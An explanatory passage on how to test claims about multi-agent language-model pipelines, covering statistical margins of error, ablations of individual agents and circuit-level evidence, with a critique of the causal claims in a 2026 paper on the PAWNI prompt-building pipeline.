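Reruns alone can test the claim about the effect, if there are enough of them. With 100 questions in each condition, a difference between 80% and 70% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, treating the two sets of runs as independent, so the true effect could be zero. With 1,000 questions in each condition, the margin is about 4 points.

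The claim about the role needs evidence from individual drafts. In the earlier example, the checker changed 20% of the drafts, and only 10% of those had been right. Out of 1,000 drafts, 700 were right and 300 were wrong. The checker changed 180 of the wrong ones (60%) but only 20 of the right ones (about 3%).

These numbers fit the claim, but they could also fit a checker that ignores the draft and answers every question afresh. To test this, the engineer could give the checker's model the questions and passages without the drafts. If its answers contradict far more than 3% of the writer's right drafts, the checker can't simply be replacing drafts with those answers. The engineer can do all of this without looking inside the network, by reading the traces and changing what the agents receive.

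To test the claim about the circuit, the engineer would need the model's weights. The first two claims provide almost no evidence for it. A checker could catch errors reliably with any of several circuits, or with many parallel mechanisms that don't form a distinct circuit. A researcher could also find a real circuit for detecting contradictions that has little effect on the pipeline's success rate, perhaps because the writer rarely contradicts its passages.

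Some researchers already limit their claims in this way. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) presents PAWNI, a pipeline of eight agents that interviews users about what they want and turns their answers into a detailed prompt. In a study with four people, participants' prompts included 42% of the recommended elements without PAWNI and 91% with it. The researchers didn't remove or replace any of the agents, so they state that they evaluated only the pipeline as a whole and can't make causal claims about individual agents.

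In the traces, an agent called the Judge gave an early draft of the prompt an average of 3.97 out of 10, and gave the version by a later agent, the Scribe, an average of 9.27 in the three sessions with a recorded score. These scores don't show how much of the improvement was due to the Scribe, because nobody knows how good the final prompt would have been without it. Sankar and colleagues plan to find out by removing or replacing agents in turn. For example, replacing the agent that asks the questions with a fixed form would test whether adapting the questions to each user makes a difference.

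The PAWNI paper is less cautious about why PAWNI's prompts led to better answers. It says the difference in completeness "directly explains" the higher ratings, but the prompts also differed in length and organisation, and all four participants had already worked on the task without PAWNI. Comparing prompts of similar length and layout that contain different numbers of the recommended elements could support that explanation.
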